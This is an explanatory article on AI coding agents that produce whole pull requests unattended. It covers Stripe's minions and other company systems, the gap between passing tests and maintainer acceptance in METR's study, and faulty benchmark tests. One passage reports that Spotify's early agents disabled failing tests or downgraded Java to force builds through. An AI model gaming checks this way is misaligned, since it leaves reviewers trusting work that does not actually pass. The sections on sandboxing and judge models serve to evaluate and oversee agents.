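# Automating software engineering with AI agents: one-shot pull requests and how often they need correction

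## Pull requests, coding agents and the aim of handing over whole changes

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read a software project's files, edit them, run commands and tests, and act on the results. Developers began using such agents widely in 2025. Many software companies now want to give an agent a short written request and get back a complete code change, ready to add to the product, with no human help along the way. Such a change is normally submitted as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can review before it is added to the main codebase. How far companies can rely on agents for whole pull requests depends on how often people have to correct the result, and on what they count as correct.

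### From a bug report to a release

Suppose an online shop has a small bug. Customers copy the discount code SPRING10 from an email, paste it into the checkout page with a stray space at the end, and get an error message. A support worker notices and writes an issue, an entry in the project's task list that describes the problem and where people can discuss it. The team assigns the issue to a developer.

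The shop keeps its code in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. The developer starts by making a branch, a separate version of the code that she can change without affecting anyone else's work. She finds the function that looks up discount codes and adds an instruction to remove any space from the end of what the customer typed. She records the edit as a commit, a bundle of related changes with a short description. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economic study of AI coding tools, describes commits as the basic unit of the system because the team can reverse any one of them later. In a second commit, she adds a test that checks that the shop accepts a code with a space after it. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site that hosts many software projects, recommends separating commits this way in its workflow guide so that a team can undo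 one change and keep the other.

Now she opens a pull request, with a summary of the fix and a link to the issue. This starts continuous integration (CI), in which a server automatically builds the program with every proposed change and runs the project's checks on it. GitHub's *Continuous integration* lists the usual ones: linters, which check style and formatting, security checks, functional tests, and a measure of how much of the code the tests run. The results appear in the pull request, beside the code.

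Another developer then reads the altered lines and asks whether the gift-card field has the same problem. It does, so she adds a commit. A commit like this one, made after submission and before merging, is a revision. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) count finding defects, improving the code, passing on knowledge and sharing ownership of the codebase among the goals of review. A reviewer can therefore have good reasons to refuse code that runs correctly.

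Once the reviewer approves, a maintainer (someone who can accept or refuse changes to the project) merges the pull request, which adds the fix to the main codebase and automatically closes the issue. Customers may still get the error message because they are using the last release. The fix reaches them when the team packages the current code under a new version number and deploys it.

### What each generation of tools leaves to people

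Demirer and colleagues sort AI coding tools into three generations, which differ mainly in how much of this sequence they cover.

Autocomplete came first. GitHub put its Copilot tool on general sale in June 2022, after a preview with more than 1.2 million developers. As a developer types, Copilot suggests the next line, or sometimes a whole function or test. GitHub (2022) reported that in files where developers had switched it on, Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python. Typing 40% of the code is much less than doing 40% of the work. For the discount bug, the developer would still have to read the issue, find the right function, decide how to fix it, and handle the commit and everything after it. Autocomplete might save her a line of code and most of the test.

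Interactive agents, also called synchronous agents, followed in early 2025. The developer describes the bug in a sentence or two and watches while the agent searches the codebase, proposes edits in several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. She approves the edits, steers the agent when it goes wrong, and takes responsibility for adding the result to the codebase. Anthropic says on its product page *Claude Code* that the program, one of the best-known of these agents, asks permission by default before it changes files or runs commands.

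Unattended agents, also called asynchronous or autonomous agents, work alone until they finish a task. OpenAI launched one, Codex, on 16 May 2025. It worked on each task in a separate, isolated copy of the codebase, usually for between one and 30 minutes. GitHub (2025) announced its Copilot coding agent three days later. A developer assigns this agent an issue, as she would to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests, adds its commits to a draft pull request and notifies her. In the shop's case, the support worker's issue could be the only thing a human writes before the pull request appears. People still choose and describe the task, and they review, merge and release the change.

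The table follows Demirer and colleagues' scheme, in which "assists" means the tool makes a person faster at that stage and "produces" means the tool generates the output itself.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agent | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Assists | Produces | Produces |
| Edited files | No role | Produces | Produces |
| Commits | No role | Assists | Produces |
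| Pull requests | No role | Assists | Produces |
| Projects | No role | No role | No role |
| Releases | No role | No role | No role |

In Demirer and colleagues' model, unless a stage is fully automated, an agent's output is worth nothing until a person has checked it. The useful output is therefore the smaller of the amount the agent generates and the amount people have time to review. Full automation is the limiting case in which nobody needs to check the output. Demirer and colleagues leave open whether unattended agents have reached it at any stage up to the pull request.

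The columns also make the two sorts of agent look more distinct than they are. Codex and Claude Code can each work in either way. Demirer and colleagues point out that the two sorts differ more in the size of the task and how closely someone supervises it than in the technology. "Unattended" is best read as describing how people use an agent on a given job.

Developers have moved along this sequence quickly. In March 2025, Cursor, a popular AI code editor, had 2.5 times as many autocomplete users as agent users. InfoQ (2026) reported that by April 2026 it had twice as many agent users as autocomplete users, and that unattended agents running in the cloud wrote 35% of the pull requests that Cursor's own engineers merged. These figures come from Cursor, and people who choose an AI editor are presumably more interested in agents than most developers are.

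### One-shot pull requests, and what it means for one to work

A one-shot pull request is one that an agent produces from a single request, with no human input before submission. The term comes from everyday engineering talk. Stripe's article *Minions* describes the payments company's in-house agents as fully unattended and built "to one-shot tasks". The agent can write a fix, run a test that fails and try again, as many times as it needs, and the pull request is still one-shot as long as no person steps in. The pull request is not one-shot if an engineer looks at the finished branch and gives the agent further instructions before submitting the result.

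So the label describes how a pull request was produced, not how good it is. People who say that an agent's change "works" may mean any of three things, and the discount bug shows how much these can differ. Suppose an agent given the issue writes a fix that removes every space from a discount code, including any in the middle. It also adds a test that uses SPRING10 with a space at the end.

The change passes the new test and all the old ones, because nobody wrote a test for a code with a space in the middle. In most benchmarks for coding agents, an automated grader counts a change as correct if it passes a chosen set of tests. CI in a working project gives much the same kind of evidence. GitHub's documentation describes a change that has passed as ready for a colleague's review or for merging, not as correct.

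In most projects, a person decides whether to merge the change. A careful reviewer might remember that the shop once issued a code with a space in it, SUMMER 10, and send the fix back. Or she might object that the agent has written a second function for tidying up what customers type when the project already has one. A hurried reviewer might merge the change because it is short and passes all its checks. The usual statistic is the merge rate, the share of submitted pull requests that maintainers merge. It doesn't show how much correction a pull request needed, because one that went in untouched and one that a developer largely rewrote during review both count as merged.

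A merged change can still fail in use. If the hurried reviewer reviewed the change, customers with SUMMER 10 start getting errors after the next release, and someone files a new issue. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that the odds of receiving a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merged pull requests as for human ones in the same projects.

The reliability gap is the difference between how often an agent's change looks finished and how often it can be merged without substantial correction. In an invented example, 85 of 100 requests end in a pull request that has a tidy description and passes all checks, and maintainers could merge 50 of those as they stand or after a small fix such as renaming a variable. The gap is then 35 percentage points. Each of the 35 takes longer to review than an obvious failure would, because somebody has to read it closely to find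 out that it isn't ready. There is no agreed line between a substantial correction and a trivial one, so estimates of the gap from different sources are only roughly comparable.

### Why companies want one-shot changes

Stripe argues for unattended coding agents on the grounds that developer attention is one of its most constrained resources. An interactive agent needs that attention for as long as it runs, while an unattended agent needs it only at the start and the end, so one engineer can have several tasks under way at once. Stripe finds this especially helpful for on-call engineers who face a series of small problems. The agents produce more than a thousand of the pull requests merged at Stripe each week. People review all of these pull requests, but none contains any human-written code.

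Engineers at OpenAI ran into the same limit. In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report that most of their colleagues could comfortably manage three to five interactive sessions at a time. Beyond that, people forgot which session was doing what, and productivity fell. Their solution was a system that monitors the team's task list and starts an agent on every open item. Another benefit they mention is that a product manager or designer can now file a request directly and get back a working feature to look at.

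The argument holds only if checking a finished change takes less attention than steering the agent would have. For a correct one-line fix to the discount bug, it plainly does. For the version that strips out every space, the reviewer has to work out what is wrong, explain it and review a second attempt, and by then an interactive session might have taken less attention. Stripe replies that an imperfect run is often still an excellent starting point for an engineer. That may well be true, but it is a different benefit from the one the company set out to get. Kotliarskyi and colleagues concede that once they stopped supervising agents, they could no longer correct them halfway through, and some results completely failed to meet the goal. They still use interactive sessions for ambiguous problems and work that needs strong judgment. Some OpenAI teams merged 500% more pull requests in their first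 three weeks with the system, but that figure doesn't measure the value of the changes.

Toolmakers have said openly that they want agents to complete whole tasks. In *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI predicted that handing tasks to several agents at once would become "the de facto way engineers produce high-quality code", though it also said then that users must review all agent-written code by hand. By April 2026, Kotliarskyi and colleagues were starting from the idea that "any open task should get picked up and completed by an agent". That same month, in *Meet the new Cursor*, Cursor's founders, Truell and Asif, looked forward to fleets of agents that ship improvements on their own, but admitted that engineers were "still micromanaging individual agents". All of these companies sell coding agents, so their statements are better evidence of the industry's aims than of its progress.

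### How much to hand over

Companies that share this aim differ widely in how much of the process they would hand over. GitHub designed its May 2025 Copilot agent cautiously, recommending it for tasks of low to medium complexity in well-tested codebases and barring whoever requested a pull request from approving it. Stripe lets its agents write all the code in a change and has a person review it. At PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, an AI reviewer can now approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

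Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI where human review of pull requests is optional and an agent can go from a single prompt to a merged change. Lopopolo warns that this depends heavily on how the team built that repository, and that others shouldn't expect the same without a similar investment. Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM goes further and forbids human review in its instructions to agents. They contrast this with the guidelines of OWASP, a software-security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, which both require a human to review every pull request.

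## How an unattended agent turns a request into a pull request

Stripe's approach falls between these policies. Alistair Gray, an engineer there, explained the process in two posts. *Inside Stripe's software factory*, a profile by the software vendor Port, dates them to 9 and 19 February 2026. Stripe calls its agents minions. The posts don't name the language models behind the agents.

Stripe's codebase is hard for an agent to work in. It has hundreds of millions of lines, and most of the backend is in Ruby with Sorbet, a relatively uncommon combination. Stripe's engineers have also written a vast number of in-house libraries, which aren't in language models' training data. The code handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year, so mistakes can be expensive.

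### The request

Most minion runs begin in Slack, a workplace chat program. An engineer tags the minion app in a thread where colleagues are already discussing a change, and the agent receives the whole thread, including any links. The request can be very short. In Stripe's *Developer keynote*, Michelle Bu, who leads developer experience, pasted a link to a documentation page and asked a minion to remove the page's "public preview" badge. The agent used the conversation to work out which repository to change.

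Engineers can also start a run from a command line, a web page or several of the company's internal sites. When CI detects a flaky test, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, Stripe's software opens a ticket with a button that starts a minion, so the engineer doesn't have to write a request. In Gray's May 2026 talk *Stripe Minions*, the run started from a ticket in Jira, a task tracker.

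A vague request can spoil a run because an unattended agent has nobody to ask what it meant. Stripe doesn't explain how minions deal with this. Bitrise, which sells automated build services, recommends that customers who build similar agents have them never wait for an answer, choose the most defensible reading, and record the assumption in the pull request. In the discount bug example, if the issue mentions only "codes with spaces", an agent that follows this rule might remove every space and note that in its description. A reviewer who remembers SUMMER 10 could then spot the mistake before reading any code. The misunderstanding would still use up a full run and part of a review, although a ten-second question could have prevented it.

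### Gathering context

Before the model starts, Stripe's fixed code opens the links that look relevant and adds their contents to the request. This takes little judgment because people have already chosen the links. Stripe leaves the search that follows to the model, since deciding what to read next requires much more judgment and depends on what the agent has just found. The agent can search the code and look up internal documentation, tickets and build results through tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software.

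By the time of its second post, Stripe had nearly 500 of these tools on one internal server, called Toolshed. A minion gets only a small selection by default, though engineers can add groups of related tools. Stripe finds that agents do better with a few well-chosen tools than with all of them.

For a similar reason, a minion receives only some of the written guidance at a time. Engineers keep files of rules for agents throughout the codebase, covering matters such as which library to use. Reading them all would fill the minion's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at one time. Nearly all the rules therefore apply only to particular directories or file types, and the minion's software adds them as the agent reaches those parts of the code.

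By the end of this stage, the model has text to work from, but that text may be incomplete or wrong. In the keynote, Bu showed the effect of incomplete text by asking Claude Code to add payments to a small website without special guidance from Stripe. For subscriptions, Claude Code suggested a Stripe interface that the company had deprecated in 2019.

*Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026) is a first-person account of building an agent system at the credit-card company Imprint. Developers there began giving agents the company's design documents and quickly realised that much of the material was wrong. They removed the worst documents and moved what they could into the code repositories, where an agent could read the actual configuration instead of an old description of it.

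The agent may also choose the wrong files. At Stripe, this could also give it the wrong rules, because an agent picks up the rules of the directory it is working in.

### An isolated machine

Each minion works on a devbox, the same kind of cloud machine that Stripe's human engineers use. Stripe keeps a pool of them ready, with recent copies of the main repositories and much of the slow setup already done, so a run can start within 10 seconds. Ordinary code is well suited to this setup because it is the same for every run.

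Unlike Claude Code in its default setting, a minion has full permissions and never asks before it acts, because any damage stays on one replaceable machine. The devbox has no access to production services or real customer data and can't freely reach the internet. This isolation also lets engineers run several minions at once without one overwriting another's files. A separate set of controls stops minions from using their tools destructively. A minion will presumably have trouble reproducing bugs that appear only with real customer data.

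### The blueprint

Stripe distinguishes two common ways of organising a language model's work. In a workflow, a programmer sets out the steps in advance and the model handles a narrow part of the job at each one. In an agent loop, the model chooses a tool, looks at the result and chooses again until it judges that it has finished. Stripe combines the two in what it calls a blueprint, the program that directs a minion run. Each step of a blueprint is either ordinary code or an agent loop with a single assignment.

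The "Implement task" step is an agent loop that takes the request and the context and produces edited files. Fixed code couldn't do this, because every task is different. "Run configured linters" and "Push changes", which uploads the agent's commits, don't use a model. "Fix CI failures" is also an agent loop, because test failures vary as much as tasks do.

Stripe runs the linters with fixed code rather than instructing the agent to run them, because fixed code is cheaper and leaves the agent fewer opportunities to make a mistake. Splitting up the work also gives each agent loop its own instructions, its own tools and a shorter conversation. Teams can write blueprints for special purposes. Some have done so for migrations (changes that move a lot of code to a new library or pattern) where the code was too irregular for a script to handle alone.

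All this guarantees only that certain steps happen. A linter checks every change, but it can't detect that the agent has edited the wrong function or solved a different problem from the one in the request. A mistake made in "Implement task" can pass through every later step.

### Checks, and one more attempt

The fastest checks run first. Software on the devbox selects the linters relevant to the change and runs them in under five seconds, and the blueprint repeats this step before it uploads anything. The uploaded branch then goes through CI, which selects the relevant tests from more than three million. If a failing test has an automatic fix, Stripe's software applies it without involving the model. Any other failure goes back to the agent, which has one chance to fix it before CI runs a second time. The branch then goes to the engineer who made the request, whether or not the agent has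 solved the problem.

Stripe and Port give different but compatible explanations for the two-round limit. Stripe says that each round costs money and takes time, and that each further attempt by a model brings less improvement. Port suspects that the limit has more to do with load on Stripe's test servers, noting that another team at Stripe had complained that AI tools were speeding up the flow of commits.

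An agent can do more harm by getting rid of a test failure without fixing its cause than by leaving the failure visible. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Jo Kelly-Fenton and Aleksandar Mitic of Spotify, whose early agents sometimes disabled failing tests or switched to an older version of Java to make a build pass. Stripe plans for future minions to check their work in a web browser as well as with tests, according to the outline of Gray's talk.

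When the run ends, the minion prepares a pull request using Stripe's standard template. The engineer who asked for the change looks at the code first. If it's good enough, they submit the pull request and ask a colleague to review it. If not, they can give the minion further instructions or finish the job by hand.

### What the weekly totals leave out

In the ten days between the two posts, the number of minion pull requests Stripe merged each week grew from more than 1,000 to more than 1,300. InfoQ (2026) repeated the higher figure in March, when Cameron Bernhardt, an engineering manager at Stripe, said the agents were "increasingly producing changes end-to-end".

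AI coding assistants contributed to many more pull requests at Stripe than minions did. In the keynote, Bu said the assistants had helped create more than 57,000 in March, not counting the one-shot ones. At 1,300 a week, minions would have added fewer than 6,000 that month. The comparison is rough because it compares merged pull requests with created ones, but it suggests that minions accounted for about a tenth of the company's AI-assisted changes.

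The weekly totals count only successes. Stripe's posts are consistent with 1,600 runs for its 1,300 merged changes, a success rate of about 80%, or with 4,000 runs, a rate of about a third. They omit how many branches engineers abandoned before submitting them, how often tests still failed after the second CI round, and how much reviewers had to correct. Port lists the measurements that Stripe has published about the system (weekly pull requests, the number of tools, the number of tests and the limit on CI rounds), and none of them measures how often a minion gets a change right.

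The 1,300 pull requests may not all have been one-shot, either. Stripe counts pull requests that contain no human-written code, so one would still qualify if an engineer sent the minion back three times before submitting its work. The growth from 1,000 to 1,300 in ten days could also reflect more engineers using minions rather than better results.

### Tighter and looser designs

Spotify gave its agent, Honk, much less freedom. Honk began as a tool for migrations across thousands of software components. Scripts had cut migration time from nearly a year to under a week for 70% of components, but the rest had too many special cases for scripts to handle. When one prompt changes thousands of components, reviewers will have trouble noticing the few changes that are subtly wrong.

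Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) ranks failures by how much trouble they cause. Failing to produce a pull request is a minor annoyance. A pull request that fails CI is worse, because an engineer has to decide whether the half-broken code is worth fixing. The most serious failure is a pull request that passes CI but is wrong.

The December 2025 version of Honk followed from this ranking. The agent could read the relevant code, edit files and request checks on its work. Other software handled everything else, including uploading the code and communicating with users on Slack. Separate software chose the checks according to the type of project, without revealing them to the agent, and returned either a brief confirmation or the most relevant error messages. If a check failed at the end, Honk opened no pull request.

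Spotify added a second language model as a judge to compare the finished change with the original prompt. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions, for example by reorganising code it wasn't asked to touch. The agent corrected itself in half of the vetoed sessions.

By March 2026, Honk no longer used the judge. Kelly-Fenton and Mitic said that it had been too rigid and had blocked valid changes, and that as models improved, verification steps in the prompt were enough. The judge's veto rate of a quarter therefore probably overstates how often the agent had gone wrong. InfoQ reports that over about six months, Honk went from 1,000 merged pull requests in three months to 1,000 in ten days.

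Spotify had also moved building and testing to a separate service, partly because the agent's Linux machines couldn't build iPhone apps. Spotify later reported in *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* that agents still do measurably worse in its more fragmented codebases, where they have less consistent code to imitate.

Ramp, a financial technology company, instead gives its agent, Inspect, the same access to the development environment as a human engineer, including databases and CI, but runs it in an isolated virtual machine. InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* described the system in January 2026. Linear's *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp's merged PRs* has since raised the figure to 75%, on a page that advertises Linear's task tracker, which supplies Inspect with context. The growth is still impressive, but it doesn't show whether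 an agent with wide access makes fewer mistakes than one with narrow access. Spotify built Honk for migrations, while Ramp uses Inspect for most of its code, and these figures for Ramp don't include failed runs.

Block's Builderbot and Stripe's minions both grew out of goose, an open-source agent that Block developed and Stripe copied and modified in late 2024. Stripe adapted its copy to work without supervision, whereas Builderbot works in a Slack thread where several colleagues can watch it plan and steer it as it goes. Block (2026) reported in June that Builderbot was merging about 1,500 pull requests a week, or about 15% of the company's production code changes. That is more than Stripe's total in February, but people may have redirected Builderbot partway through any of those changes, so the figure doesn't measure how well one-shot requests work.

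Imprint's system, fleet, keeps agents working after they submit a pull request. It responds whenever a reviewer comments, a build fails or another change creates a conflict. Imprint's engineers had found that these chores multiplied as they ran more agents, and the engineers were losing track of their tasks. *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* reports that its author merged 170 pull requests in seven days in November 2026, 153 of them written on fleet. The other 17 were more nuanced changes, centred on the user's experience, and came from an agent setup on the author's laptop. A fleet pull request can be one-shot and still go through several revisions before it is ready, and the total doesn't show how many did.

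The newest of these systems, built by the online fiction platform Inkitt, is closer to Stripe's. InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026), published in November, describes an agent that works in short-lived containers, has a limited number of retries and produces a draft pull request. It also saves its progress so that it can resume a run. Models had improved considerably since February, but Inkitt uses the system only for small, low-risk changes and requires a person to approve each one.

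### How failures compound over a run

Runs can fail often even if each step is quite reliable. Suppose a run has five steps: understanding the request, finding the right files, writing the change, testing it and preparing the pull request. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and any one failure ruins the run, then all five succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and nearly a quarter of runs fail.

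The same arithmetic helps explain why blueprints are useful. If Stripe can turn two of the five steps into fixed code that practically never fails, only three risky steps remain, and the success rate rises to about 86% with the same model.

A check after each of the original five steps could detect every failure and allow one retry. If the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, both attempts at a step fail 0.25% of the time, and the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time. That estimate is too high, because a task the agent has already failed once is probably harder than average. Spotify's agent recovered from about half of its judge's vetoes. At that rate, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole run about 88%. A second retry that also worked half the time would raise the success rate of the run to 94%, and a third to 97%. Each retry adds less than the one before,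 which Stripe gives as a reason for stopping early.

Real checks also miss some failures. The last row of the table assumes that each check catches 80% of failures, an invented figure, and that half of the retries succeed. If a retry fails, the run stops and goes to a person, but if a check misses a failure, the run continues and nothing later detects the mistake.

| Out of 1,000 runs | Correct | Finished but wrong | Returned to a person |
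|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 774 | 226 | 0 |
| Checks catch every failure, half of retries work | 881 | 0 | 119 |
| Checks catch 80% of failures, half of retries work | 859 | 45 | 96 |

Even the imperfect checks cut the number of runs that look finished but are wrong from 226 to 45. Correct runs increase much less, from 774 to 859. Much of the benefit of checking comes from stopping bad runs before anyone has to review them. The model doesn't include false alarms, which were the reason Spotify gave up its judge. Each false alarm causes a retry and may block a good change.

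Independence is the least realistic of the assumptions. The original five steps would all succeed in 95% of runs if every failure fell on the same few difficult tasks, and in 75% if no two failures fell on the same run. The real figure is probably between these, because a task that is difficult at one step tends to be difficult at the others. This correlation makes the 77% somewhat pessimistic, but it also makes retries less useful, because the agent repeats the same misunderstanding on its second attempt.

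## Changes that pass the tests but would not be merged

Most published scores for coding agents come from automated graders. A company that wants one-shot pull requests also needs to know how many of the passing changes a maintainer would accept. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark OpenAI released in August 2024 that AI companies treated as the standard test of coding ability until early 2026.

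### How SWE-bench Verified marks a change

The benchmark's 500 tasks each come from a GitHub issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a profile of the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A human developer has already fixed each issue in a pull request that also added or changed tests. The benchmark's software restores the project to its state just before the fix and gives the agent the code and the issue's text, but not the new tests.

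When the agent has finished, the grader runs two sets of tests. The first set came with the human fix, and its tests failed on the old code but should now pass. The tests in the second set passed before the fix and should still pass. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes, and nobody reads the code.

Suppose the shop's discount bug became a task like this. The fix that removes every space would pass here too, despite breaking SUMMER 10. But if the developer had put her own fix in a new function, clean_code, and her test called it directly, an agent that made the same correction inside the existing lookup function would fail, because the test calls a function that the issue never mentioned.

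Both errors arise because she wrote the test to check her own fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* likewise says that the tests in pull requests validate one specific change and don't set a standard that every correct solution would meet.

### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four active maintainers, recruited by email, reviewed changes that the grader had already scored. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Most of the issues were small, and the human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average.

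The AI changes came from Epoch AI's runs of five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR uploaded the changes to private copies of the projects on GitHub and asked the maintainers to review them much as they would in real life. The maintainers accepted each change or requested corrections, and gave their main reason. They reviewed 296 AI changes, of which 265 had passed the grader and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, mixed in with the AI ones, all of which the projects had merged at the time. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes people had written, but concedes that the maintainers may have recognised some.

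The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. Some of the refusals presumably reflect differences of taste between maintainers, or standards that have risen since. METR treats the 68% as a measure of this noise and divides every acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the model's normalized score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The grader passes all of the human changes, so its scores stay the same.

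On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. Without the normalization, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of the models' attempts and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 33% after normalization. Before normalization, maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI changes that had passed the grader. METR says maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing changes, even after allowing for noise.

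The baseline is less certain than the other figures because it comes from only 47 human changes. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the normalized gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap is large at either end of the range, but the estimate isn't precise to a decimal place.

A reviewer may also request trivial corrections, which don't count towards the reliability gap. METR partly dealt with this by asking the maintainers to rate how close each change was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The human changes averaged about 90%, which suggests that many of the refusals concerned finishing touches. METR then counted an AI change as a success if it was rated above 80%, as about 85% of the human changes were. The agents' success rates were still only about half of what the grader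 gave them, so trivial corrections can't explain most of the gap.

### Why the maintainers refused them

METR sorted the refusals by main cause. The mildest was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's standards. Some changes fixed the issue but broke something else. The most serious failures didn't properly fix the issue, even though they passed the tests written to check the fix.

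The mix of problems differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its passing changes didn't do what they were supposed to. With Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many attempts that would have failed the tests a few months earlier now had only quality problems, which a grader can't detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

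METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes using the grader's results and about eight minutes using the maintainers' decisions. Both figures involve some extrapolation because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

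The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker, and five models are too few to settle the question. The grader's scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference drops to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and could easily be zero. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

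### What the study's conditions leave open

METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt at each issue and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems, such as failing to follow a project's standards.

Allowing only one attempt is a fair condition for judging one-shot pull requests, because by definition nobody comments on a one-shot change before the agent submits it. The lack of guidance is less fair. Stripe, for example, gives its agents written rules for each part of the codebase, and such rules might prevent many of the refusals over quality. They would probably help less with changes that don't fix the issue.

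The review was artificial. CI couldn't run on such old versions of the projects, so the maintainers had no linter or test results and knew only that the changes had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents, since many maintainers would send back a fix without tests. Finally, their decisions had no consequences, unlike the decisions behind merge rates in public projects.

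In an earlier exercise, METR's own staff had reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Those tasks were far bigger, with human fixes averaging more than 500 lines, so the results aren't strictly comparable. The larger study added real maintainers, blind review and the human baseline. METR suggests that the larger study's findings make it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed experienced developers down in another of its trials, in early 2025.

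The newest model in the study is now more than a year old. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes Joel Becker, one of the researchers, as saying that AI capabilities are doubling every three to six months and that even a tenfold gap can close quickly at that pace. The percentages describe agents from 2024 and 2025, and newer tests are needed to show whether today's agents have closed the gap.

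### Faults in the tests themselves

METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the grader. It checked this assumption on the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where valid work had failed. But METR hadn't chosen those changes at random, and OpenAI had just reported a much less favorable result.

OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being that many of the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, perhaps partly because few passable tasks remained.

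This could make METR's gap too large. In the most extreme case, the agents solved all of those faulty tasks, and maintainers would have accepted the solutions as often as other passing changes. The normalized gap would then be about 15 points instead of 24. The real effect is probably smaller, because models also fail tasks simply because they are hard.

OpenAI's second reason is contamination. The issues and their fixes have been public online for years, and some were in models' training data. A model that has memorized the human fix has an advantage even on a faulty task, because it can reproduce the function name or error message that the test checks for. Contamination therefore inflates scores most on the tasks with the worst tests.

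OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic but are built from projects' past changes in much the same way. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, using an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and five experienced engineers each reviewed them separately. The agents' investigation put the number of broken tasks at 200, and the engineers' reviews put it at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

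It found four kinds of fault. Some tests require details that the prompt never specified. Some prompts omit a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer, and others point the model towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults mostly cause good work to fail. In the fourth, the tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this fourth fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%.

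If about 30% of the tasks are broken and 70% are sound, a model with a pass rate of 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. It could have passed them by luck, from memory or because the tests checked too little. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in explaining away their failures, but this part of its finding also casts doubt on their successes.

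### Grading for what a maintainer would accept

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and also wrote the marking criteria. The agent gets a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing and style, which is some of the guidance that METR thought might help.

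Some of the criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer wouldn't merge a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns marks for each criterion it meets, with some criteria weighted more heavily than others. The criteria that aren't blockers cover matters such as readability, which wouldn't necessarily stop a merge.

Several kinds of check feed into the mark:

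- Hidden tests check whether the change works. Where a correct solution might use different names or wording, a language model adapts the tests to fit it.
- The project's own build and style checks must pass.
- The grader runs the agent's tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail. A test that passes there can't be detecting the bug.
- Limits on which files the agent may touch, and on how many lines it may change, catch unnecessary rewriting.
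- A language model reads the change and judges its quality against the maintainer's written criteria.

Before a task is used, its author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past the grader, then writes a correct solution that differs from the official one to see whether the grader rejects it. These checks should reveal both errors in the discount-code example.

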